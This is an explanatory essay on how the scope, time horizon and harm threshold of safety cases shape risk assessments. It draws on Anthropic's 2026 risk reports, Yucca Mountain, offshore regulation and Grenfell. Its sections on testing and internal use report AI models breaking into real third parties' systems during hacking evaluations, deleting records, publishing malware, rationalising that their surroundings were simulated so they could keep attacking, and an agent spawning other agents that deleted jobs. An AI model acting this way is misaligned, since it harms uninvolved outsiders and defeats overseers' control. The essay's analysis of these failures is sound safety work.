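Many published assessments cover a single model, but Anthropic described its *Risk Report* (February 2026) as an assessment of "Anthropic's activities as a whole", including models that only its own staff used. The report covered four kinds of catastrophe. In one, individuals or small groups use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible".

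The rating depended heavily on classifiers, which are filters that read a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic disclosed that it had exempted up to 10,000 people at a life sciences company, government users with security clearances, and a few hundred others. It considered whether someone might abuse an exemption. In a footnote, it discussed periods when the filters might stop working, which it expected to be rare.

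One such period had already lasted about nine months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) quotes the August report's account of it. The filters had not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The gap lasted eleven months in total, from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, or roughly 2,700 each. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic now considers many of those vendors' checks inadequate. The group was nearly five times as large as the number of people Anthropic had exempted on purpose, excluding government users, whom it did not count.

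Anthropic wrote in August that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company raised the February rating to "low".

It also had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, screen everything people had typed on the platforms during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations on topics with both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse.

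This is fairly good evidence that the gap did no serious harm. But under the rule that the hospital applied to its 5,000 test questions, finding nothing in 30 random transcripts means that up to about a tenth of the red-teaming transcripts, or some 38, could still contain something worrying. The red-teaming transcripts are also the hardest to judge, because red-teamers were supposed to ask for dangerous material. Anthropic is further reassured that most conversations were short, because it thinks a novice would need help over weeks or months. In February it had admitted that it could not be confident about this.

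### How a wide scope hid the gap

Anthropic left out contractors without saying so, just as the hospital left out telephone callers. But the hospital said that its safety case covered people who use the chatbot, which might lead a reader to wonder about everyone else. Anthropic said that it had assessed all its activities, so readers had no reason to ask about contractors. If it had claimed to cover only "customers and employees", somebody might have asked. Ulrich worried about this when he warned against believing that one's own view is comprehensive.

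Anthropic's method made the omission likely because it started from the exemptions the company had granted, and nobody had knowingly granted this one. Anthropic also sent identical test prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to check that the filters blocked the same material on each, but this test could reveal faults only on those three routes. Analysts who started from the loss would have asked how anyone could get prolonged, unfiltered help from a model, and then traced every route by which people reach one. The staff who ran the feedback platforms could have told them about the route through those platforms.

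By the test applied to the Nimrod and the other accidents, missing the contractors was partly a boundary error and partly bad work. A careful analyst who started from Anthropic's list of exemptions would have missed them. But they were within Anthropic's stated scope, so an ordinary inventory of who used the models should have included them. METR's (2026) outside review of the February report covered only its section on automated research.

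Anthropic changed the rating because of who had access to the models, not because it had revised its view of what biological information they could provide. Adding one group of people was enough to change the rating, much as adding the contractors made the invented financial adviser fail its assessment. Anthropic also inferred an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That seems right, because whatever let this exclusion go unnoticed for eleven months could have let others go unnoticed too.

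### Harm done during testing

According to PBS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and it called the break-in a "significant security incident". The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July and later found a fourth.

Anthropic (2026) examined the incidents in a longer assessment. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target computer and retrieve a secret. The same outside partner built all the exercises. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

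The AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August, in tests where it had deliberately allowed internet access. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's reading of Anthropic's report, gives the institute's figures.

| Models tested | How they got online | What they did outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models | Escaped from a sealed environment | Broke into Hugging Face's servers |
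| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Misconfiguration | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Misconfiguration | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records |
| Unreleased Claude research model | Misconfiguration | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped on realising they were real |
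| Claude Mythos 5 | Misconfiguration | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed |
| Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol | The institute allowed it | Took 19 actions against real targets |

A safety case for a released model could be sound and still not cover incidents that happen during testing. Released versions come with safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic found that those on Claude Fable 5, its public version of Mythos 5, would have blocked its three main incidents. Testers remove such safeguards to see what the model can do without them. The tests that provide evidence for a safety case can therefore expose outsiders to a more dangerous version of the model than the one the case covers. The companies whose systems the models entered were not customers or users, and had not agreed to take part in a test.

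The incidents were rare as a share of all tests. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents it found came from six runs, or about one in 23,500 transcripts. The AI Security Institute ran a single challenge 122 times, and models acted against real targets in ten runs, or 8 percent. The two rates are not comparable because the institute chose one challenge and deliberately opened the internet connection. Even the lower rate matters when a developer runs hundreds of thousands of such tests.

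### A careless test or a misaligned model

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures. If that were the whole explanation, sealing the test environments properly would solve the problem, and a risk assessment could treat testing as a separate security issue.

After a closer look, Anthropic decided that the models had also behaved badly. It found that they tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and that they were willing to cause harm to finish a task. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the internet was real, it mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, it was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 percent of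 the time, but always after stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what this predicts.

Anthropic thinks these faults are unlikely to appear in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to mount a cyberattack. That is plausible, and the safeguards on released models add protection. But Anthropic also says it saw no warning of misalignment this severe in its testing before release. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution inside the permitted area. Since that untested combination of conditions surprised Anthropic, it has limited grounds for confidence about others.

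The earliest incident took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February report. When Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by its models to be "very low but not negligible", it did not know that one of them had already broken into strangers' systems. Knowing this might not have changed the rating, which concerned models undermining organisations that rely on them.

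In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents, but said its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. The report has no separate chapter on hacking, although rud.is considers hacking the largest single influence on what changed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) finds it odd to leave cyber risks out of the main categories "even now". Readers can at least see this exclusion in the list of chapters, but it fits poorly with Anthropic's proposals for governments, which cover offensive cyber operations.

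### Writing the boundary into the test

None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. They included a statement that there was no internet access, which was false. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to write the boundary as an instruction rather than a statement of fact, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies when somebody has left a connection open.

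Testers also have to confirm that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, check that the exercise has a solution, and monitor the model so they can stop it. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models until these rules were in place. It admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Earlier in the year it had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, but it says this effort "missed" evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

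Ziosi and colleagues had predicted this kind of trouble where one organisation's work meets another's. The partner built the environment and Anthropic supplied a model without its usual safeguards, so the danger came from the combination. The new rules address such combinations in hacking tests. Some of Anthropic's partners also use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards for other work, and at the end of August the company was still writing rules for those partners.

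### Whether the EU's research exemption applies

The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before its provider places it on the market. If this exemption covers the hacking tests, the act may give the European Commission no power over what happened in them, however serious the harm. The exemption still requires researchers to comply with other EU law.

The exemption arguably covers these tests, because developers ran them to find out what their models could do, mostly before release, and it describes that kind of testing. The main difficulty is its last sentence: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." A model breaking into a real company seems to be in real-world conditions. But the act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended Claude to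 attack real companies. Under that definition, a laboratory test in which the model reaches real systems by accident could remain exempt, even though a planned trial with volunteers would not.

Article 55 supports the opposite conclusion. It requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. If everything before release were exempt, the word "development" would have little effect. A developer could answer that the word refers to flaws that arise in training and remain when the model goes on sale.

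Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and it was already publicly available when the AI Security Institute ran its tests in late July. Anyone arguing that Mythos 5 had not yet reached the market would have to explain why different filters make it a different model from Fable 5. The exemption is easier to defend for the research model that Anthropic never sold.

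Whichever reading prevails, the exemption makes most sense if tests stay inside the laboratory. It spares researchers from meeting the standards for a finished product, which is reasonable when they are the only people exposed. In 2026, tests at more than one developer did not stay inside the laboratory.

### Use inside the company

A model can also affect the world without being released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that appears to be more capable than anything Anthropic sells. Staff use it heavily for coding, AI agent work and generating data, but the company has no plans to release it. A risk assessment that begins when a product goes on sale would not cover it.

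Under its scaling policy, Anthropic must cover an internal model in its risk reports if it decides the model could pose risks of misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has already assessed. At a minimum, this includes any model that does large-scale research fully autonomously. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis.

The condition does not mention weapons, so a report need not include an unreleased model just because it could help someone make one. This omission matters in practice. In April 2026, according to The Next Web, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had gained access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of finding out.

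Anthropic now reviews a model before its own staff start using it widely. Mowshowitz welcomes this but notes that the review is much shorter than the one before a public release, consists mostly of discussions among senior people, and has to rely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic first used Model 2 only in a limited way, in places with better controls, and had not yet run the full set of tests that it runs before a release.

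The August report also describes an accident inside Anthropic. According to rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic was not logging that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents, which people discovered only when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

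Other developers have also begun to address internal use, though mostly for their most capable models. Google said in September 2025 that it would extend its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its capability level for AI research. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the framework's highest level, "Critical". Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because the company could not rule out critical hacking ability.

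California's SB 53 goes further by requiring every large developer to describe in its safety framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments they make of that risk. The act exempts these summaries from the state's public records law, so officials may learn a good deal about internal use that the public cannot check.

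### What self-disclosure can and cannot reveal

Anthropic could fairly reply that it found and published most of these gaps itself. Nobody forced it to correct a six-month-old rating. It says it disclosed the filter failure partly so that other developers would look for similar ones, and The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic appears so often in this account because it publishes more than its competitors, not because its assessments have been shown to leave out more. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the risk reports, now calls himself a "big fan". He had expected mistakes at least as bad as these, but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all.

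Disclosure still depends on someone searching the right records. Anthropic searched its hacking tests only after OpenAI's announcement, and the first search missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident. The company found them in August while collecting material for METR, which is to investigate all four incidents independently. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The search was harder for the feedback platforms and the runaway agent, because the failure that removed the control also removed the record of what happened.

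A company also chooses what to withhold. Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare part of the August draft with internal messages, documents and code, and published the resulting review. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft was largely faithful but that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review also objected to the redaction of an entire incident, which it described as among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but kept the incident redacted.

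Outsiders have had less success in choosing which questions are answered. In August, the US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model used internally had acted outside its authorised environment. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company's reply had not addressed this question.

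## Time horizon: how long a safety claim is meant to hold

Casar's question covered one past year, but safety claims concern the future. People easily confuse three periods when they discuss how far ahead those claims extend. The validity period is how long a claim is meant to hold before somebody has to review it. The harm horizon is how far ahead the assessment counts harm. The service life is how long people keep using the system.

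The safety case for the hospital's chatbot is valid for one year. Suppose it counts only injuries expected within that year, and the hospital uses the chatbot for eight years. A yearly review can keep the claim current throughout. But suppose the nurses slowly get out of practice at explaining fasting rules, and by year five they no longer notice when the chatbot gives a wrong answer. None of the first four safety cases will count the resulting injuries, because each includes only injuries expected within 12 months. Reviewing the case more often would not fix this, but counting injuries over a longer period might.

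### Yucca Mountain and the 10,000-year limit

The best-documented dispute about how far into the future a safety case should count harms concerns Yucca Mountain, in the Nevada desert. In 1987, Congress made it the only candidate for a national repository for highly radioactive waste. The plan was to put up to 70,000 tonnes in tunnels 1,000 feet underground, inside metal containers with shields to keep water off. Part of the waste is neptunium-237, which takes more than two million years to lose half its radioactivity.

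The Department of Energy (DOE) would build and run the repository, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would decide whether to license it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to set the radiation limits, and a 1992 law required it to base them on the advice of the National Academy of Sciences.

*Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit appeals court, recounts the Academy's 1995 advice. The Academy found "no scientific basis" for stopping at 10,000 years. It recommended judging the repository at the time of greatest risk to people, which might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years after burial, or later still. It said scientists could assess most of the repository's physical behaviour over about a million years, because the rock would stay stable for that long.

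EPA's 2001 rule still limited doses only for the first 10,000 years. DOE had to show that during this period, a hypothetical person living about 18 kilometres south of the repository, in the direction the groundwater flows, would receive no more than 15 millirem of radiation a year from the waste. Americans receive roughly 300 millirem a year from natural sources. DOE also had to calculate the highest dose after 10,000 years, but according to NRC's matching licensing regulation, *§ 63.341 Projections of peak dose*, "No regulatory standard applies to the results of this analysis".

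DOE had projected that releases would peak after about 400,000 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* (2008). The limit therefore applied for the first 2.5 percent of that time. Resilience's *Court Deals Blow to Effort to Bury Nuclear Waste in Nevada*, a news story from the time of the ruling, reports that the government predicted the mountain would hold nearly all the radioactivity for 100,000 years. By about 300,000 years, though, the dose at the site's boundary would be many times the legal maximum.

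The cut-off also shaped what DOE told the public. In its 2002 environmental impact statement, DOE said it expected no effects on public health beyond those the limits allowed "during the 10,000-year period after closure", a claim that could be true whatever happened at the peak.

### The court's ruling and the million-year rule

Nevada and several environmental groups sued, and in July 2004 the court struck down the 10,000-year period on fairly narrow grounds. Congress had told EPA to act consistently with the Academy's findings, and EPA had openly rejected them. The judges said it might have been "a very different case" if EPA had started from the Academy's advice and then adjusted it for policy reasons. They did not rule that 10,000 years was too short to protect the public, and they left Congress free to change the law. The ruling is therefore weak support for the view that every safety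 assessment should run until the risk peaks.

The D.C. Circuit accepted that Ed Goedhart, who lived 18 miles from Yucca Mountain, had a real grievance and could bring a case. Leaking waste might not reach his community for thousands of years, but the government planned to bury the waste near his home in his own lifetime. In Ulrich's terms, he acted as a witness for people who could not speak for themselves, such as those born in the year 300,000.

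In 2005 EPA proposed extending the period to a million years, with a limit of 350 millirem a year after the first 10,000 years. It based that figure on the approximate difference in natural radiation between Amargosa Valley, the nearest town, and Colorado. Most people who commented on the new limit opposed it. The final rule, EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), lowered the later limit to 100 millirem, and the NRC adopted it for licensing in 2009.

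| | First 10,000 years | From 10,000 to 1 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 rule | 15 millirem a year | DOE calculates the peak, no limit |
| 2005 proposal | 15 millirem a year | 350 millirem a year |
| 2008 rule | 15 millirem a year | 100 millirem a year |

Suppose DOE had forecast a peak dose of 200 millirem a year in the year 400,000 (an invented figure). The same repository would have passed under the 2001 rule and the 2005 proposal but failed under the 2008 rule.

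EPA also had to decide which forecast to compare with the limit, since DOE's model produces hundreds of them. In 2005 it proposed using the median for the period after 10,000 years, because a few extreme results can dominate an average. For example, if nine of ten equally likely forecasts were 10 millirem and the tenth were 2,000, the median would be 10 but the mean would be 209. Commenters objected that the median would hide the bad scenarios, and EPA returned to the mean in the final rule.

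The later limit is still more than six times the early one. The Congressional Research Service reports EPA's estimate that 100 millirem a year carries a yearly cancer risk of about 5.75 in 100,000. Over a 70-year lifetime that comes to about 4 in 1,000, which critics said no regulator would accept today. They accused EPA of openly giving future generations less protection. EPA replied that international bodies already recommend 100 millirem as a limit for the public. Robert Fri, who had chaired the Academy's committee, told a Senate committee that applying the stricter limit for a million years risked "excessive conservatism", because EPA already made cautious assumptions about the exposed person. He was speaking for himself, and his committee had not recommended any particular limit.

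### Whether anyone can forecast that far

EPA defended the original 10,000-year cut-off mainly by arguing that distant forecasts are unreliable. A computer model can calculate a dose for the year 500,000 without the result being reliable enough to base a licence on. DOE called a much longer period "unprecedented, unworkable, and probably unimplementable". EPA also argued that the 10,000-year limit would focus attention on the containers and the design, which engineers can control. AI companies make a similar argument when they restrict a safety case to what they control.

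The forecasts give reason for doubt. *Yucca Mountain 2008 Performance Assessment* (Hansen, Brooks and colleagues) describes a model with 392 uncertain inputs, from corrosion rates to the frequency of volcanic activity. The researchers ran it with 300 combinations of inputs, and the predicted radiation doses varied widely. When they repeated this with new samples, the averages were much the same. This shows that 300 combinations were enough to get a stable average, but not that the model is right about the distant future.

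The official estimate also changed a great deal. In 2004, newspapers were reporting predictions of doses many times the legal maximum. By 2008, DOE put the highest average dose over the whole million years at 2 millirem a year, well below even the stricter limit. Better designs and models may explain the drop, but a forecast that can change so much in four years deserves some caution. DOE itself warned that the estimate might change again if somebody successfully challenged its assumptions.

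None of this explains why the dose limit should stop at 10,000 years. The Academy thought nobody could predict human behaviour more than a few centuries ahead, so even EPA's original 10,000-year period was far too long by that standard. EPA assumed that people would go on living much as they do now, and it could make the same assumption for a million years. The Academy also saw no point near 10,000 years at which forecasting the rock's behaviour stopped being feasible. Uncertainty is a good reason to give figures for later years less weight, as EPA did in 2008, but removing the limit after 10,000 years meant accepting any later dose, however large.

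A short horizon can also exclude a type of hazard from an assessment. Hansen and colleagues found that if no earthquake, volcanic event or faulty container disturbed the repository, the dose was zero for the first 20,000 years. An assessment that stopped at 10,000 years could therefore include releases caused by those events, but it would miss any caused by ordinary ageing, which would take more than 20,000 years.

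In 2005, EPA proposed letting DOE leave out of its million-year assessment any process that made no significant difference in the first 10,000 years. This alone would have carried the same gap into the longer period, because DOE could have ignored general corrosion, which EPA considered certain to happen and a major cause of failure later on. EPA therefore proposed an exception for corrosion.

The government later abandoned the project without burying any waste there, so nobody will find out which forecast was closest.

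### Reviews every ten years and every five

Operators of most other hazardous facilities can revise their safety claims as they learn more. In the European Union, nuclear plants must undergo a full safety review at least every ten years. Britain also uses ten-year reviews, while the United States licenses reactors for longer periods and relies more on continuous inspection. A periodic review covers ageing, the combined effect of small modifications, accidents elsewhere and advances in knowledge. The operator also compares the plant with modern standards, so a plant can fall short even if it has not changed since the last review.

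Offshore operators in Britain must review their safety cases thoroughly at least every five years, or sooner if the regulator orders it. Under the original 1992 regulations, they had to resubmit the documents every three years, but new regulations in 2005 let a safety case last for the life of the installation. Before making a major change, an operator must revise the safety case and get the regulator to accept it.

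An inspection can also force an early rethink of a safety case. In 2018, engineers at Hunterston B, a nuclear power station in Scotland, found more cracks in one reactor's graphite core than its safety case allowed. The reactor stayed shut for more than two years. In August 2019 Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation let the station's other reactor restart, but only for about four months of operation unless the operator could justify more. The ten-year cycle was too slow for cracks known to be spreading, so the regulator tied the validity period to the expected rate of cracking.

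Such triggers work only if somebody acts on them, and TEPCO did not act on its tsunami estimate in time. Even so, the older industries can usually say what would end a safety claim early, who would notice, and who could then shut down the plant.

### How long AI assessments last

AI developers review their claims much more often. Anthropic's policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, and Google DeepMind limited one of its safety cases to four months. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies generally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if they have reason to think their argument no longer holds. California requires large developers to review their safety frameworks once a year. OpenAI's 2025 framework also ties reviews to events, such as when a change in how people can use a model makes an earlier assessment inapplicable.

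These intervals are sensible for a fast-moving technology, but they only concern how long a report stays valid. A company could update its report every month and still count only the harm it expected in the following month.

Anthropic (2025) relied on conditions instead of a date in its pilot sabotage risk report, which assessed whether its model Claude Opus 4 might take actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report ends with a table of claims that the argument depends on, each with an example of what might undermine it. Some examples involve the model itself:

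- A newer model reasons better by a margin worth at least three months of progress at the early-2025 rate.
- Anthropic widely deploys a newly fine-tuned model without checking its alignment again, unless the extra training was a small patch.

Others involve the people around it:

- Fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model does in a setting where it could cause serious harm.
- No human expert regularly reviews some critical area of safety research closely enough to catch serious problems.
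- A major government that uses Claude comes to rely on an AI system for high-stakes decisions.

This is more informative than an expiry date, because a reader can check whether the argument still applies. It also shows how quickly such an argument can become outdated. Anthropic took most of its evidence from before 20 August 2025 and finalised the report on 26 October. Opus 4 had come out in May, so a model that kept up the early-2025 pace would have reached the three-month limit in August. By October, Anthropic had released two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which it said the report did not cover. The report did cover Opus 4.1, a smaller update.

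The pilot also shows why the three periods need separate names. Its validity could end with the next model, but its harm horizon was open because Anthropic set no limit on how much later the catastrophe might come. This combination is better than a long validity period with a short harm horizon.

Conditions are weaker than dates in one respect, because somebody has to notice when a condition fails. Anthropic also treats most of the listed events as grounds for further investigation, so the claim does not lapse automatically when one occurs. It would be safer to combine a list of conditions with a date by which somebody must check them all. There is little published analysis of how to design such checks for AI. Ziosi and colleagues' survey of open problems covers most of risk management but leaves out monitoring and review to keep its scope manageable.

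### A hazard that doubles every six months

A short validity period can make a growing risk look small. Suppose an AI system has a 0.01 percent chance of causing a disaster in its first month of use. The chance then doubles every six months, perhaps because users connect the system to more and more equipment. With m as the number of months since release:

chance in a given month = 0.01 percent × 2^(m/6)

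Adding the months together gives the following totals. All the numbers are invented.

| Period | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|
| First 4 months | 0.05 percent |
| First year | 0.24 percent |
| First 2 years | 1.2 percent |
| First 3 years | 5 percent |

A safety case for the first four months covers less than 1 percent of the three-year risk. If the monthly risk had stayed at 0.01 percent, it would have covered about 11 percent. The last four months carry a risk of about 1.9 percent, some 40 times that of the first four. A developer could correctly calculate and honestly report the risk for the first four months, yet a customer planning to use the system for three years would learn almost nothing about the risk over that period.

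A developer might naturally reply that it will renew the safety case every four months. Suppose it tolerates a risk of up to 0.1 percent in each period. The risk is 0.048 percent in the first period and 0.076 percent in the second, so both pass. It would be 0.121 percent in the third, so the developer withdraws the system after eight months. The total risk is then about 0.12 percent instead of 5 percent.

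That is a large improvement, and the developer only had to estimate the next four months correctly each time, which is much easier than forecasting three years. For a system that its developer can monitor and switch off, frequent renewal is probably better than an elaborate prediction of year three.

However, the calculation assumes that each review detects the rising hazard. An earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 weapons rating would have helped only if somebody had thought to look at the contractors' platforms. It also assumes that the harm appears soon after its cause. If a system plants errors in medical records that injure patients two years later, the first six four-monthly reviews may find no injuries.

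The developer also has to be willing and able to withdraw the chatbot. After eight months, the hospital may have dismissed the nurses who used to answer patients' questions, so withdrawing it would also cause harm. A reviewer who knows this will be tempted to raise the limit to 0.15 percent, and four months later to 0.2 percent. The developer can reduce the temptation by committing to the limit before release and keeping the old service available, but both cost money.

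### Weights that nobody can recall

Renewal helps least with models whose weights the developer has published, because anyone can download the weights and run the model. The developer may publish a revised assessment, but it cannot make people delete their copies or install new safeguards. In the example above, the review after eight months would correctly show that the risk had become too high, but about 4.9 of the 5 percentage points would still lie ahead.

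An open-weight model stays in use as long as somebody finds it useful. Its abilities can also grow after release, as people train it further, remove its safeguards or connect it to better tools. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to allow for this by training the larger one to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. They concluded that it still fell short of the "High" level in OpenAI's framework. Testing the worst version that outsiders might build is the right approach for a release that nobody can undo. But the researchers used the methods of 2025, and somebody could apply better methods to the same weights in 2028.

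The risk may also fall with time. As newer models overtake an old one, criminals gain less from using it, and defenders get better tools. Whether the danger from a particular set of weights rises or falls is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between hacking, where software companies can patch their products, and biology, where defences take years to build. A developer that publishes weights should therefore say when it expects the risk to peak and why. The Academy gave EPA much the same advice about waste, which, like published weights, would be impractical to retrieve.

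### Harms too slow for any one review

Some harms may never cause a large change between one review and the next. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future in this way without any AI system disobeying its instructions. Economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI does the same work more cheaply, the companies and states that replace people will tend to outcompete those that don't. People then lose much of their bargaining power, and a loss in one area speeds up losses in others. For example, a company that no longer needs many workers might use its profits to lobby for laws that suit it. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be irreversible.

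People might prevent this by using AI to protect their interests, and voters could keep the legal power to tax and regulate whoever owns the machines. The argument is also mostly theoretical. The mechanism is plausible, but the argument doesn't show how fast it would work or whether it has started. Still, assessments of individual models are poorly suited to finding this kind of harm, because each new model would add only a little to it.

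Suppose a government reviews its use of AI every four months and opens an investigation if the share of decisions made by officials has fallen by more than 5 percent since the previous review. If the share falls by 2 percent each time, no review will trigger an investigation. After 30 reviews, or ten years, the share will be only about 55 percent of its original level. A condition in Anthropic's pilot report has a similar problem. It fails if credible reports emerge that a major government relies heavily on an AI system, but reliance that grows a little every month may never make the news.

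More frequent reviews would make this worse, since each would cover a smaller change. The nuclear industry's ten-year reviews suggest a better method, which is to add up all the small modifications and compare the plant with a fixed standard. The government in the example could decide in advance how much of their original role its officials must keep, and compare their current role with the original.

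Someone would still have to make that comparison, and a single developer lacks the data and authority to make it for a whole society. But a developer can state how far ahead its assessment counts harm and whether it expects the risk to be higher afterwards. Even under the 2001 rule, DOE had to calculate and publish the peak dose, so critics could point out that the limit stopped applying long before the danger ended.

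## Affected population: whose harm counts, and how much harm is enough

The radiation limit at Yucca Mountain protected one hypothetical person living south of the site, so it would have been the same whether ten people or ten thousand drew water there. Other safety rules count people, and some ignore an accident unless it hurts enough of them at once. The smallest harm that a rule or assessment counts is its harm threshold. Ziosi and colleagues point out that organisations decide at the start of risk management which kinds of harm to emphasise and which people to consult. Older industries have had to revise those decisions, usually after a disaster.

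### An oil spill that hurts no workers

After the Piper Alpha disaster, the UK government's *Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* defined a major accident by its harm to people offshore and damage to the installation. A fire, explosion or toxic release counted if it killed or seriously injured somebody on the installation or working in connection with it. The definition also covered major structural damage, a helicopter hitting the platform, certain diving failures, and any other work accident that killed or seriously injured at least five people. A leak that polluted 100 miles of coast without hurting a worker or damaging the platform would not have counted.

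In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil then flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. Under the British definition, the deaths and the loss of the rig would have made this a major accident, but the oil spill would not have counted towards that classification. The European Union's *Directive 2013/30/EU* (2013) cites the accident as one reason for reviewing offshore safety, and also aims to protect the marine environment and coastal economies.

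Britain put the directive into effect in July 2015 through the *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, which added major environmental incidents to the definition. Operators now have to assess the potential for such an incident and describe the results in the safety case, according to the trade body Oil & Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case*. The regulations also require operators to treat platforms that normally have no crew as if people were on board, so a spill from one can count even if an explosion there would injure nobody.

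The extension covers an environmental incident only if it results from one of the other listed accidents, such as a loss of well control that could kill somebody. A leak that could never hurt a worker or damage the structure falls outside the definition, even if it kills seabirds. A major environmental incident must also involve damage to the environment, so a fishing village's lost income is not enough by itself, even though the directive was meant to protect coastal economies.

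The older definition, without environmental harm, also still applies in internal waters such as estuaries and sea lochs. *Selection Criteria for Investigation of Notified & Reported Incidents* (2017), a guide for inspectors at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), calls the two definitions "nearly identical for all practical purposes". That is fair for workers, but an operator's safety case in an estuary need not treat a spill as a major accident in its own right. Pollution law does still apply there.

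### The 18-metre line

The Grenfell Tower fire in London killed 72 people in June 2017. England now regulates "higher-risk" residential buildings more strictly, and the people who manage them must prepare a safety case report. A building with at least two homes qualifies if it is at least 18 metres high or has at least seven storeys. A six-storey block 17 metres high does not qualify, even if most of its residents use wheelchairs.

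Judith Hackitt, who led the government's review after the fire, proposed a threshold of ten storeys. Many of the people the government consulted thought this would include too few buildings, so the government chose 18 metres. It then added the seven-storey test because some feared that developers would design buildings to avoid a limit based on height alone.

In September 2024, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry criticised the use of height alone to define higher-risk buildings as "essentially arbitrary in nature". It thought that a building's use mattered more, especially if people who would have difficulty escaping were likely to live there, and it asked for an urgent review. The Building Safety Regulator carried out the review and recommended no change (*Definition of higher-risk buildings*, 2025). The housing ministry agreed. Jugdoyal (2025), in *Letter on government response to definition of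 higher-risk buildings review*, told councils and fire services that the regime already uses a building's use as a proxy for vulnerability. It does so only in part, because the stricter rules on design and construction cover hospitals and care homes only if they are tall enough, and the duties that apply once people move in do not cover them.

The regulator's practical reasons for keeping the line are fairly strong. Two people measuring the same building will agree on its height but may disagree about how vulnerable its residents are, and residents change. Lowering the line to 11 metres would bring in 71,000 to 79,000 more buildings, roughly a sevenfold increase, and the regulator already takes five or six weeks to convene a specialist team for a new application. If the wider regime covered every building badly, it might protect fewer people than the current one.

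The regulator's statistical argument is weaker. Between April 2010 and March 2025, 10.8 people died per 1,000 fires in flats of ten or more storeys, compared with 4.3 in blocks of four to nine storeys and 5.7 in blocks of one to three. The regulator says this shows that height still tracks the risk of death, but the lowest blocks had a higher rate than the middle ones. The figure for the tallest blocks also includes Grenfell. If those blocks had about 740 fires a year (an assumed figure), Grenfell's 72 deaths would account for the whole gap between 10.8 and 4.3. The data also group six- and seven-storey blocks together, so they cannot show whether the line between them is in the right place.

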